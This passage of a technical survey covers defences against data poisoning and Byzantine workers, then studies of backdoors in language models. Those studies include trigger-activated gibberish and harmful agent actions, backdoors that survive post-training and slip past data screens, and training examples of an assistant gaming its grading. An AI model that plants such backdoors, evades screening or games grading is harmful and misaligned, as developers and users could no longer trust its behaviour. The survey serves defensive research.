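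Rose and Oprea tested backdoors on the handwritten 1s and 7s, with a distance limit equivalent to about one pixel changing from black to white. Certified accuracy was still above 45% with 2% of the training images corrupted, whereas an earlier method that added noise without sampling gave no useful guarantees beyond 0.5%. But a rule that always answered "1" would be right about half the time under any attack. The benefit of limiting the size of the changes also disappears quickly as the limit rises. On the full set of digits, doubling the limit lowered the certificates almost to those of plain bagging. Adding noise to labels helped only on two-class tasks. The experiments required 10,000 models for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

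### Bounding every possible training run

Voting and smoothing both change how a developer trains. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates certificates for a single model with a given training procedure. The method tracks a range for each of the model's parameters that includes every value the parameter could have reached if an attacker had made any of the allowed changes to the data. If every model within the final ranges gives the same answer to an input, no allowed attack could have changed that answer.

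Suppose each training step averages 100 gradients, limits each gradient to between −1 and 1, and moves the parameter by a tenth of that average. An attacker who controls one of the 100 examples can shift the average by up to 0.02 in either direction, and the parameter by up to 0.002. After the first step, the range of possible parameter values is 0.004 wide. At the next step, the gradients of honest examples are uncertain too, because they depend on the parameter, so the range usually grows faster than it would from the attacker's direct influence alone.

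The certificates are sound, meaning that they never guarantee a prediction that an allowed attack could change. But they are incomplete, meaning that the method may fail to certify a safe prediction, because the ranges include combinations of parameter values that no real training run could produce. Sosnin and colleagues cover both attackers who can make only small changes to examples and attackers who can insert anything.

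Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that the ranges can become too wide to be useful after a few training steps, especially with many classes, and that researchers had tried the method only on small networks. An earlier version, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), acknowledges that voting methods work with larger models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues combined the two approaches by using parameter ranges to certify the individual models in a vote.

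### Attackers who adapt during training

Some systems keep learning from their users, which lets an attacker watch the model change and choose each planted example accordingly. A vote certificate covers only a certain total number of changes to the training data, so an attacker who keeps planting examples eventually exceeds it. If 0.1% of incoming examples are planted, a certificate that covers 15 changes reaches its limit after about 15,000 examples. Wang and Feizi describe a defense that trains the voting models on data from different periods, which protects against attacks that start late or don't last long.

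Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study an attack that can continue indefinitely. Each incoming example is planted with probability η, and the attacker chooses each planted example after seeing the model's current parameters and everything that has happened so far. Their guarantee bounds the model's long-run average loss.

To obtain it, the developer picks a function λ that assigns a score to every possible setting of the parameters θ. If ℓ(θ) is the loss and θ′ the setting after the next update, the long-run average loss is at most the largest value, over all settings and all examples the attacker could plant, of

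ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ),

where E denotes the expected value. Suppose this value never exceeds 0.2 and the scores lie between 0 and 10. Over 1,000 steps, the expected losses and the expected changes in score add up to at most 200. The score can fall by at most 10 in total, so the losses alone add up to at most 210, an average of 0.21. Over a longer period the contribution of the score becomes negligible, and the bound approaches 0.2.

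Any choice of λ gives a valid bound, but it is difficult to find a bound that is both tight and practical to compute. Bose and colleagues found such bounds only for estimating an average and for two-class linear classifiers. They also used the bounds to choose how much regularization or noise to give a learner, weighing its loss on clean data against the worst loss an attacker could cause.

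## Training with many contributors when some are dishonest

In distributed training, many machines, called workers, each keep a share of the data. In every round, a central server sends out the current model, each worker returns a gradient as its update, and the server averages the updates to adjust the model. Federated learning is distributed training in which the workers, such as phones or hospitals, do not share their data. The server never sees the data, so it can judge workers only by the updates they send.

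In the standard model, Byzantine workers can send anything, see the honest updates and coordinate with one another. A single Byzantine worker can control a plain average. Suppose nine honest workers send the number 1. The tenth can make the average −5 by sending −59, since (9 − 59)/10 = −5. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no linear combination of the updates, even one with unequal weights, tolerates a single Byzantine worker.

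### Rules for combining updates

The server therefore needs a different aggregation rule, the function that combines the updates into one. Suppose seven workers each send one number. The five honest workers send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which average 3, and the two Byzantine workers each send 1,000. The plain average of all seven numbers is about 288.

The robust averages work here too. For single numbers, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median both equal the ordinary median, which is 4. The trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest values and also gives 4.

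With n workers, of whom b may be Byzantine, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − b − 1 nearest neighbours, and returns the update with the lowest score. In the example, each update has four neighbours. The update 3 has the lowest score, 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. The two false updates are identical, but the four nearest neighbours of each include three honest updates, all nearly 1,000 away. As long as Byzantine workers are a minority, they can't get low scores just by sending identical updates. The original version of Krum used one neighbour fewer and, as *ByzSecAgg* (2023) explains, required n to be more than 2b + 2. MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, and averaging five here gives exactly 3.

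Centred clipping starts from a guess and calculates the difference between each update and that guess. It shortens any difference longer than a set radius to that radius, adds the average difference to the guess, and repeats. With a guess of 3 and a radius of 2, each false update contributes a difference of +2 instead of +997, and the first pass moves the guess to 3.57.

Clipping moved this guess towards the false updates even though the guess was exactly right. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) proved that large outliers bias clipping in this way and proposed ignoring any update outside the radius. Under this rule, the guess in the example stays at 3. The researchers trained a handwritten-digit classifier with 20 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and ran six attacks. The new rule's lowest accuracy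 across the attacks was 95.0%, compared with 88.1% for the coordinate-wise median and 9.8% for a method equivalent to clipping.

All these rules require the server to see each update separately, which conflicts with privacy systems that reveal only the total.

### How far a rule can miss

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a common measure for these rules. A rule A is (b, κ)-robust if, for any updates x₁, …, xₙ and any set H of n − b workers,

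‖A(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_H‖² ≤ κ · average over i in H of ‖xᵢ − x̄_H‖²,

where x̄_H is the average of the updates from H. Since H could be the honest workers, the rule's squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates.

If b of n workers are Byzantine, no rule can have a κ below b/(n − 2b). With 100 workers, this lower bound is 10/80 = 0.125 if 10 are Byzantine and 20/60 ≈ 0.33 if 20 are.

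To see why, suppose 90 workers send 0 and 10 send 1. If the 10 that sent 1 are Byzantine, the honest updates have no variance, so the rule has to return exactly 0. But those 10 could be honest hospitals that treat an unusual group of patients, and 10 of the workers that sent 0 could be Byzantine. The honest average is then 10/90 = 0.111, the variance is 0.0988, and returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.0123, one eighth of the variance. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it cannot tell from them whether the workers that sent 1 are Byzantine or honest with unusual data.

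The table gives proven upper bounds on κ with 100 workers. The bounds come from formulas that Wang and colleagues list, except those for Krum and MultiKrum, which come from newer formulas.

| Rule | 10 Byzantine | 20 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible for any rule | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 2.7 |
| Centred clipping, with the right radius | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| MultiKrum, averaging n − b updates | 2.6 | 4.4 |
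| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Krum | 6.6 | 7.8 |

The newer formulas come from *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, February 2026), which describes its result as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had covered a slightly modified version under an older definition. Practitioners already preferred MultiKrum to Krum because it did better in experiments. The new bounds are consistent with that preference but don't prove it right, because the ranges for the two methods overlap. With 10 Byzantine workers out of 100, the smallest valid κ lies between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum and between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum. The 2026 paper plots these bounds but reports no training runs.

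### The error that more training can't remove

Honest workers send different updates partly because their data differ (heterogeneity) and partly because each worker usually computes its gradient on a small random batch, which adds sampling noise. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, April 2026) calculates how much each source contributes to the final error.

They describe heterogeneity with two numbers, G and B. If fᵢ is the loss on worker i's data and f_H the average loss over all honest workers, then at every setting of the parameters

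average over i in H of ‖∇fᵢ − ∇f_H‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇f_H‖²,

where ∇ denotes the gradient. G is the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero. It is positive if, for example, two hospitals' patients really do need different predictions. B measures how much the disagreement grows as the average gradient gets larger.

Momentum reduces the sampling noise. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients, for instance 90% of its previous average plus 10% of the new gradient. Random errors from different batches then largely cancel, while the differences caused by the data remain because they point in much the same direction every round.

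Ruan and colleagues proved that with momentum the error from sampling noise shrinks towards zero as training continues. What remains is a squared gradient of order

κG²/(1 − κB²).

When the average gradient has length g, the aggregation rule's squared error can be κ times the variance of the honest updates, or κ(G² + B²g²). Once that error is as large as g², it can cancel the gradient, and training stalls. Setting the two equal and solving for g² gives the same expression. With the trimmed mean's κ of 0.84, the floor is 0.84G² if B is zero and more than 5G² if B² is 1. When B² reaches about 1.2, there is no guarantee.

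The floor is unavoidable for an analysis that uses only κ. Ruan and colleagues proved this by constructing an artificial rule that makes the largest permitted error at every step, so a particular rule may do better. But *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) cites a proof that no distributed method can give a useful guarantee if the Byzantine share exceeds 1/(2 + B²), which is 10% when B² is 8.

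In Ruan and colleagues' experiments, 17 workers trained a model to classify handwritten digits. When the workers' data were similar and each gradient came from a single image, robust aggregation rules with momentum were nearly as accurate as ordinary averaging, while the same rules without momentum did much worse. When the data differed greatly and the batches were larger, momentum made almost no difference, and both versions were less accurate than averaging even though no worker was attacking. With 4 Byzantine workers and data that differed greatly, momentum helped against all three attacks tested, but a gap remained.

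Because (b, κ)-robustness bounds the gradient error an attack can cause, methods designed for inexact gradients also work here. Gaucher and colleagues used this to reduce the number of communication rounds. If the loss curves 100 times more steeply in some directions than in others, the number of rounds falls by a factor of about 10. But in the worst case, the Byzantine share their method can tolerate also falls by a factor of 10, ignoring constants.

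### Making honest updates more alike

The server can also reduce the variance among honest updates before it applies an aggregation rule. Bucketing, which resembles median-of-means, puts the updates into random buckets, averages each bucket and passes the averages to the rule. However, one Byzantine worker can corrupt its whole bucket's average. If 25 of 100 workers are Byzantine and each bucket holds two updates, up to 25 of the 50 averages are corrupted. Buckets of two can therefore cut a rule's breakdown point from 50% to 25%. In Wang and colleagues' tests with 20 workers, rules with bucketing failed with more than 4 attackers, while the same rules without it withstood at least 6.

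Allouah and colleagues' alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of the n − b updates closest to it, including itself. In the example with seven workers, every honest update becomes 3, the average of 1 to 5. The two false updates become 402.4, because each is averaged with the other and with 3, 4 and 5. Mixing therefore changes the median of the seven updates from 4 to 3.

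Mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most 8b/(n − b) · (κ + 1). With 1 Byzantine worker out of 100, the bound for the coordinate-wise median falls from 4.1 to 0.4. With 10, the bound shows no improvement, rising from 5.1 to 5.4. Mixing compares every pair of updates, which takes about as much computation as Krum.

The method did better in experiments than the bound suggests. The next table gives its lowest accuracy across five attacks when 4 of 17 workers were Byzantine and the workers had very different mixtures of handwritten digits. Ordinary averaging without attackers reached 98.0%.

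| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Under its worst attack, Krum alone did no better than guessing, which would be right about 10% of the time. The figures somewhat overstate performance because they use the highest accuracy reached at any point in training. Wang and colleagues found that mixing failed with 30% Byzantine workers when the honest workers' data differed most, because an honest update's nearest neighbours then included false ones.

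### Robust averages for large models

The bounds on κ don't grow with the number of parameters, but the variance that κ multiplies does, because it sums the differences in every parameter. The filter for robust averages avoids this growth by using only the largest variance in any one direction. But finding that direction takes too long for a model with a billion parameters. Earlier implementations split each update into chunks of about 1,000 numbers and filtered the chunks separately, which weakened the guarantee.

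*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) presents RandEigen, a filter whose running time is almost proportional to the size of the updates. It first compresses each update with a random projection, which approximately preserves the distances between updates. The length of the compressed update grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. RandEigen then filters the compressed updates until the largest variance stops changing, so it needs no preset threshold. Finally, it averages the original versions of the remaining updates.

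At 1,000 parameters, RandEigen was about 15 times as fast as an earlier filter, and above 8,000 it was more than 300 times as fast. Lee and colleagues also tested it against HiDRA, an attack designed to defeat such filters, with 20% of workers Byzantine. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 93.4% with RandEigen and about 10% with two earlier filters, compared with 94.5% without an attack. On a language model that classified the sentiment of text, accuracy was 92.7% with RandEigen and 43.7% and 47.1% with the earlier filters. In a backdoor attack on the same language model, RandEigen reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 6.6%. Without an attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

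HiDRA exploits the chunks and fixed thresholds of earlier filters. RandEigen has neither, so these results are weaker evidence about attacks designed for it. The proof covers only cases where less than one twelfth of contributors are Byzantine, although the defence worked in tests with up to about a third. The proven bound is also loose. When 5% of contributors are Byzantine, it allows an error of about 188 standard deviations, while the best achievable error is on the order of 0.22.

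### False data and false gradients

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in one setting, a worker that trains correctly on false data can do as much harm as one that can send any gradient. In that setting, each user has a personal model that training pulls towards a shared one, the losses are convex, and a user who supplies enough data gets a personal model that fits them.

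Suppose an attacker can steer the shared model to a target by sending false gradients that converge to a fixed value. Some personal model would then have that value as its true gradient. By supplying enough data for the system to learn that personal model, the attacker can bring the shared model arbitrarily close to the target. This attack is harder to detect than sending false gradients, because the attacker can hand over the whole dataset and prove that it performed every calculation correctly.

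Poisoned data and false gradients can still differ in how they affect a model's performance on new data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, studied how much the trained model can change when one honest example changes. This sensitivity limits how far the model's performance on new data can differ from its performance on the training data. For convex losses and an aggregation rule with the best possible training error, poisoned data add a term of order b/(n − b) to the sensitivity, while false gradients add a term of order at least √(b/(n − 2b)). With 40 of 100 workers corrupted (b = 40, n = 100), these terms are 0.67 and 1.41, ignoring constants. The proof that the two attacks differ applies only when at least a third of the workers are corrupted.

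The gap arises because a Byzantine worker can watch the other updates and switch to a different attack when a single honest example changes, whereas poisoned data stay the same throughout training. This doesn't contradict the equivalence, under which the attacker can choose the false data to suit the honest data.

If the attacker can change only labels, a robust rule may do worse than the plain average. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, give the example of users who mark spam as legitimate in an organisation's email system. False labels can push a gradient at most a distance A from the honest average, so if 10% of workers are poisoned, the plain average moves by at most A/10. A robust rule's error depends instead on the honest differences. By the bound in the first table, the trimmed mean could be off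 by about 0.92 times the typical honest difference, so the plain average has the better guarantee unless A is more than about nine times that difference. Peng and colleagues proved that when the honest workers' data differ enough, the plain average achieves the best possible order of error.

### Choosing a value for b

The server has to choose b without knowing how many workers are Byzantine. Wang and colleagues found that setting b too low can let false updates through and make training diverge, while setting it too high only increases the error. A cautious server can therefore assume that just under half of its workers are Byzantine.

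Even this assumption fails if one attacker can create most of the contributors. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. They argue that systems should train only on data with a cryptographic signature from a known source. If each source has only one identity, signatures stop an attacker from outnumbering the honest contributors with fake accounts, though they don't guarantee that the data is true.

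## Why large language models strain these guarantees

Unlike a server in federated learning, a company that trains a large language model on the web can't count its contributors, because anyone who publishes a page may become one. Even a bound on the corrupted fraction η may not help much. The number of planted documents needed for a simple backdoor in a language model is small and hardly grows with the amount of training text, so a corrupted fraction close to zero can be enough.

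### Counting documents

Language models begin with pretraining, learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of that text. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption an attacker would have to plant more documents, and attacks on the largest models would be impractical.

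Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents placed at random in the training data, three with 250 and three with 500.

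Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones.

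With 250 planted documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked on the larger model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smaller one.

The team got similar results when it resumed the pretraining of an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

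The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, between 50 and 90 planted examples gave an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The researchers fitted a curve to their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On that curve, a dataset 100 times as large requires only three or four more planted examples for the same success rate, though other curves might fit about as well.

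Clean text probably protects so little because it almost never contains the trigger, so it rarely contradicts what the model learns about the trigger from the planted documents. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. They also did not put their poisoned models through realistic safety training.

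### What a fixed count does to the guarantees

Suppose an attacker always plants 250 documents, and the developer makes the training set ten times as large. The corrupted fraction falls to a tenth, so the bound on average error improves, but the backdoor works as well as before. At η = 0.00016%, ERM's bound of 2η allows only about 0.0003 percentage points of additional error, and a model with a working backdoor can still satisfy that bound.

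Filters do no better when the planted share is this small. The spectral signature method needs a gap between planted and clean examples of about 24 standard deviations when 1% of examples are planted, and more than 1,900 when 0.00016% are.

Partition aggregation seems better suited to the problem, because its certificates cover a set number of changes rather than a fraction of the training data. That number is half the winning lead in votes, so covering 250 added documents requires a lead of 500. This takes at least 500 separately trained models, even if they all agree. Rewriting a document counts as two changes, so covering 250 rewritten documents takes at least 1,000 models.

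The largest model in the experiment trained on about 260 billion tokens. Splitting that data 500 ways leaves 520 million tokens per model, enough to train 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would replace one model with 500, each a five-hundredth of its size, and would have to run all of them for every answer.

A vote among far fewer models might still stop this attack, since even 100 documents were too few to control a model in the experiments. With five models, each part of the data would contain about 50 of the attacker's 250 documents. An attacker who could direct documents to chosen parts would need about 250 in each of three parts, or 750, to control a majority. This estimate relies on results for one simple backdoor, so it does not guarantee protection against an attacker who finds a way to succeed with fewer documents.

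### Damage that does depend on the fraction

The corrupted fraction matters much more for general degradation. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with gibberish or with unexpected switches into French. They then measured perplexity on clean text and compared each model with one of the same size that had trained on clean data for the same time. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law,

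Δ ≈ C · η^a,

where C and the exponent a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a is 1, reducing the corrupted fraction to a thousandth also reduces the damage to a thousandth.

The fitted exponents were generally not whole numbers, which is surprising because a simple argument gives an exponent of 2. Training on clean data ideally ends at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. Corrupting a small fraction η of the data moves the parameters a distance proportional to η, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. Doubling η should therefore quadruple the damage. Halder and colleagues prove this for smooth losses, so real training must violate at least one of the proof's assumptions.

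The suggested cause is rare, extreme examples that carry useful information. A learner can limit each example's influence, but a strict limit discards some of that information, while a loose one gives planted examples more influence. The best limit depends on η, and adjusting the limit to η can produce a fractional exponent.

The exponent relating damage to the corrupted fraction η is known exactly for a simplified form of linear regression, in which a number q describes how rare extreme values are. If every feature appears in many clean examples, they dilute the effect of planted examples, and the exponent is 2 − 2/q. If each feature appears in only a few clean examples, one planted example can control a feature, η determines only how many features are controlled, and the exponent is q/(q + 2). When q is 2, the exponents are 1 and ½, so reducing η by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by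 a factor of 100 in the first case but only 10 in the second.

A backdoor's trigger resembles a feature in the second case, since clean text hardly ever contains it.

The researchers have not established the assumptions that link this simplified model to language models. They also tested larger fractions of corrupted data than most backdoor studies, and they warn that the power law may not hold for arbitrarily small fractions.

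### Whether backdoors survive later training

After pretraining, developers turn a language model into an assistant through post-training. This usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers and training on human preferences, often followed by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. If these stages removed backdoors, poisoned web text would matter much less.

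Souly and colleagues tried two partial versions. In the first, they continued pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the planted examples into the data.

The second version targeted the planted behaviour. The backdoor made models switch to German, so the team trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and the same approach brought it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Safety training may work similarly against a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because it teaches the model to refuse them. But a developer can't prepare examples against a behaviour no one has anticipated.

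Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) ran a more realistic test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters to act as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining text and kept every later training stage clean. The backdoor was meant to make the agent take a harmful action when a trigger appeared.

The backdoor persisted through all the later stages. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest model took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of test requests after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The final rate increased with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never took the action, and they did as well as unpoisoned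 models on tests of ability, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

These results are for the more effective of two triggers. With the other, the largest model's final rate was only 10.5%. Preference training again made almost no difference, probably because none of the clean data contradicted what the model had learned about the trigger.

The attack needed far more than 250 documents to work this well, since a share of 0.1% is roughly 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the weaker trigger, the largest model took the harmful action on just 1.4% of test requests, compared with 20% at the 0.1% share. So 250 documents is not a universal threshold, and the number needed probably depends on the behaviour, the trigger and later training. Even so, 2,500 documents were only 0.0005% of the text.

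Because developers can't be sure that their data are clean, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it carries them out. The check doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it still has to recognise a harmful action.

### Errors and attacks in preference data

Post-training data can be corrupted too, since developers often buy it from outside contractors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

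Robust versions of these methods often start from random label noise. Suppose each comparison is recorded the wrong way round with a known probability η below one half. Let ℓ(A, B) be the ordinary loss on a comparison that says A is better than B. The learner can replace it with

[(1 − η) · ℓ(A, B) − η · ℓ(B, A)] / (1 − 2η),

which on average equals the loss on the correct comparison.

For example, suppose that A is better, that the loss is 0.31 for "A is better" and 1.31 for "B is better", and that η is 20%. The corrected loss is −0.02 if the comparison is labelled correctly and 1.64 if the label is reversed. Weighted by their probabilities of 80% and 20%, these average 0.31, which is the loss without noise.

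The correction divides by 1 − 2η, which also magnifies the random variation in the data by a factor of 1.7 when η is 20% and 5 when it is 40%. Noisier comparisons therefore require a larger sample. If the developer sets η too low or too high, some of the bias remains.

A backdoor attacker would choose which comparisons to reverse, not reverse them at random. If the attacker supplies all the comparisons that contain a trigger and reverses every one, the error rate among them is 100%, even if it is 1% overall. The corrected loss then trains the model towards the wrong answer whenever the trigger appears.

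Developers can also defend RLHF against corruptions chosen by an adversary. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Fitting it is then a standard classification problem, so a developer can apply a method such as SEVER, though this does not rule out a backdoor. A small average error in the reward model is not enough if the comparisons omit kinds of answers that the language model later produces. Training rewards the language model for finding answers that the reward model scores too highly, so a robust method needs either comparisons that cover those answers or a penalty for uncertain scores.

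Experiments suggest that the corrupted fraction matters more for preference data than for pretraining data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of the comparisons in RLHF failed to produce a backdoor that worked on every kind of request.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

One recommendation in the NSA guidance is to add more clean training data to outnumber the planted examples, so that the model "forgets" them if there are only a few. One suggested method is augmentation, which creates slightly altered copies of existing examples. Augmentation may also copy any planted examples the developer hasn't removed.

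The evidence for this advice is mixed. Clarke and colleagues cite a case in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased source almost stopped one model from passing a preference to another. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, more clean data made almost no difference. Clarke and colleagues found that more clean data can even strengthen a backdoor.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from such data if both started as the same model. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A model trained on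 both sets answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or none.

Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, so longer training does not explain the result. The researchers also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the planted share. The rate of German answers was highest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the lists were planted, and zero when all or none were.

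A small image classifier behaved similarly. The researchers added a white patch to 500 training images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They tested whether the patch made the classifier mistake other, unpoisoned digits for 7s, and it did so 9.8% of the time. The rate rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of other digits instead lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%.

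Clarke and colleagues think the clean data resolve an ambiguity. Every planted list has two features, the number task and the name Michael, and the model could associate German with either. Training tends to link German to the task, the more prominent feature, so mentioning Michael in an ordinary question has no effect. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

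They express this in a simple regression model. If n_p is the number of planted examples and n_c the number of clean ones, the share of the trait that appears when a question contains the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here q measures how similar the clean examples are to the planted ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constant a describes how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and c describes how strongly it resists linking the trait to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% when the model trains on 5,000 planted examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 76%, while adding the same number of unrelated examples leaves it at 3%.

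The constant c in the formula acts like a number of clean examples that contain the trigger without the trait. Adding 10,000 real examples of this kind would raise c to 11,500 and reduce L from 76% to 29%, but the developer would have to know the trigger to add them deliberately.

The formula doesn't explain every result, since 50,000 planted lists were enough to create the backdoor in one of the models without any clean data. The language-model experiments also tested only two small models, and only in fine-tuning, not pretraining. When planted examples were so rare that a training step contained fewer than one on average, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again. Planted documents would normally be much rarer than that in web-scale pretraining, so following the NSA's advice may be harmless there, even if it helps little.

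The findings are more troubling for developers who screen each batch of data separately. A filter finds only numbers in the lists, and a test model trained on the planted lists alone behaves normally. In October 2026, Anthropic also reported that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Clarke and colleagues saw a similar problem with examples of an assistant gaming how its work was graded. Each example included an instruction asking for this behaviour, which was meant to keep the model from behaving badly without the instruction. When the researchers trained a model on these examples alone and tested it with the instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the examples were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. With an ordinary instruction, it stayed at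 4.5%.

A developer who combines data from several suppliers therefore has to test a model trained on the mixture, and the test will miss a backdoor unless it includes the trigger or something close to it. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as its templates or tags, before mixing the data, so they can't become triggers. They have not yet tested this, and it would not remove a trigger an attacker hid in the text itself.

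## What robustness costs

Robustness has drawbacks whether or not anyone attacks. Partition aggregation loses accuracy because each model trains on less data, and in distributed training, differences between honest workers leave an error that more training can't remove. Other drawbacks affect several families of methods. Robust algorithms tend to discard rare but honest examples, some would take too long to run, privacy protection can interfere with them, and most depend on a guess about η.

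### Rare but honest examples

Most robust methods reduce the influence of examples that look unusual or that the model fits badly. A mislabelled scan has both properties, but so does a correctly labelled scan of a rare disease. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why an algorithm can't reliably separate the two. Suppose 50,000 bird photographs include just one of a particular species. If the species makes up about 1 in 50,000 future photographs, learning its label is worthwhile. If it is far rarer, learning the label achieves almost nothing. A single photograph doesn't show which is the case, so an algorithm that ignores such examples loses some useful ones.

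Rare types can add up to a large share of the data. In a Zipf distribution, a common model of how often words and objects occur, the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. In Feldman's model with ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

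Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this on ImageNet. They trained 2,000 models on random subsets of the images and measured how much more often a model labelled an image correctly if it had trained on that image. For about 32% of the images, the difference was at least 30 percentage points. Some of these memorized images were mislabelled, and others were just unusual. Removing them all from the training set lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6 points. This average loss is modest but concentrated on particular inputs. For 1,298 test images, 2.6% of the test set, accuracy depended heavily on exactly one memorized training image.

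Robust training can also disadvantage particular groups of people. *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (Roh, Whang and colleagues, 2021) applied trimmed loss to COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, after flipping 10% of the labels. The smallest of the four combinations of gender and outcome had the highest loss throughout training, so trimming removed its examples most often. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 53.6%, but a measure of the disparity between men and women also rose, from 12.3 to 14.5 points. When the false labels were concentrated in one group, however, trimming reduced the disparity from 66.8 to 57.3 points.

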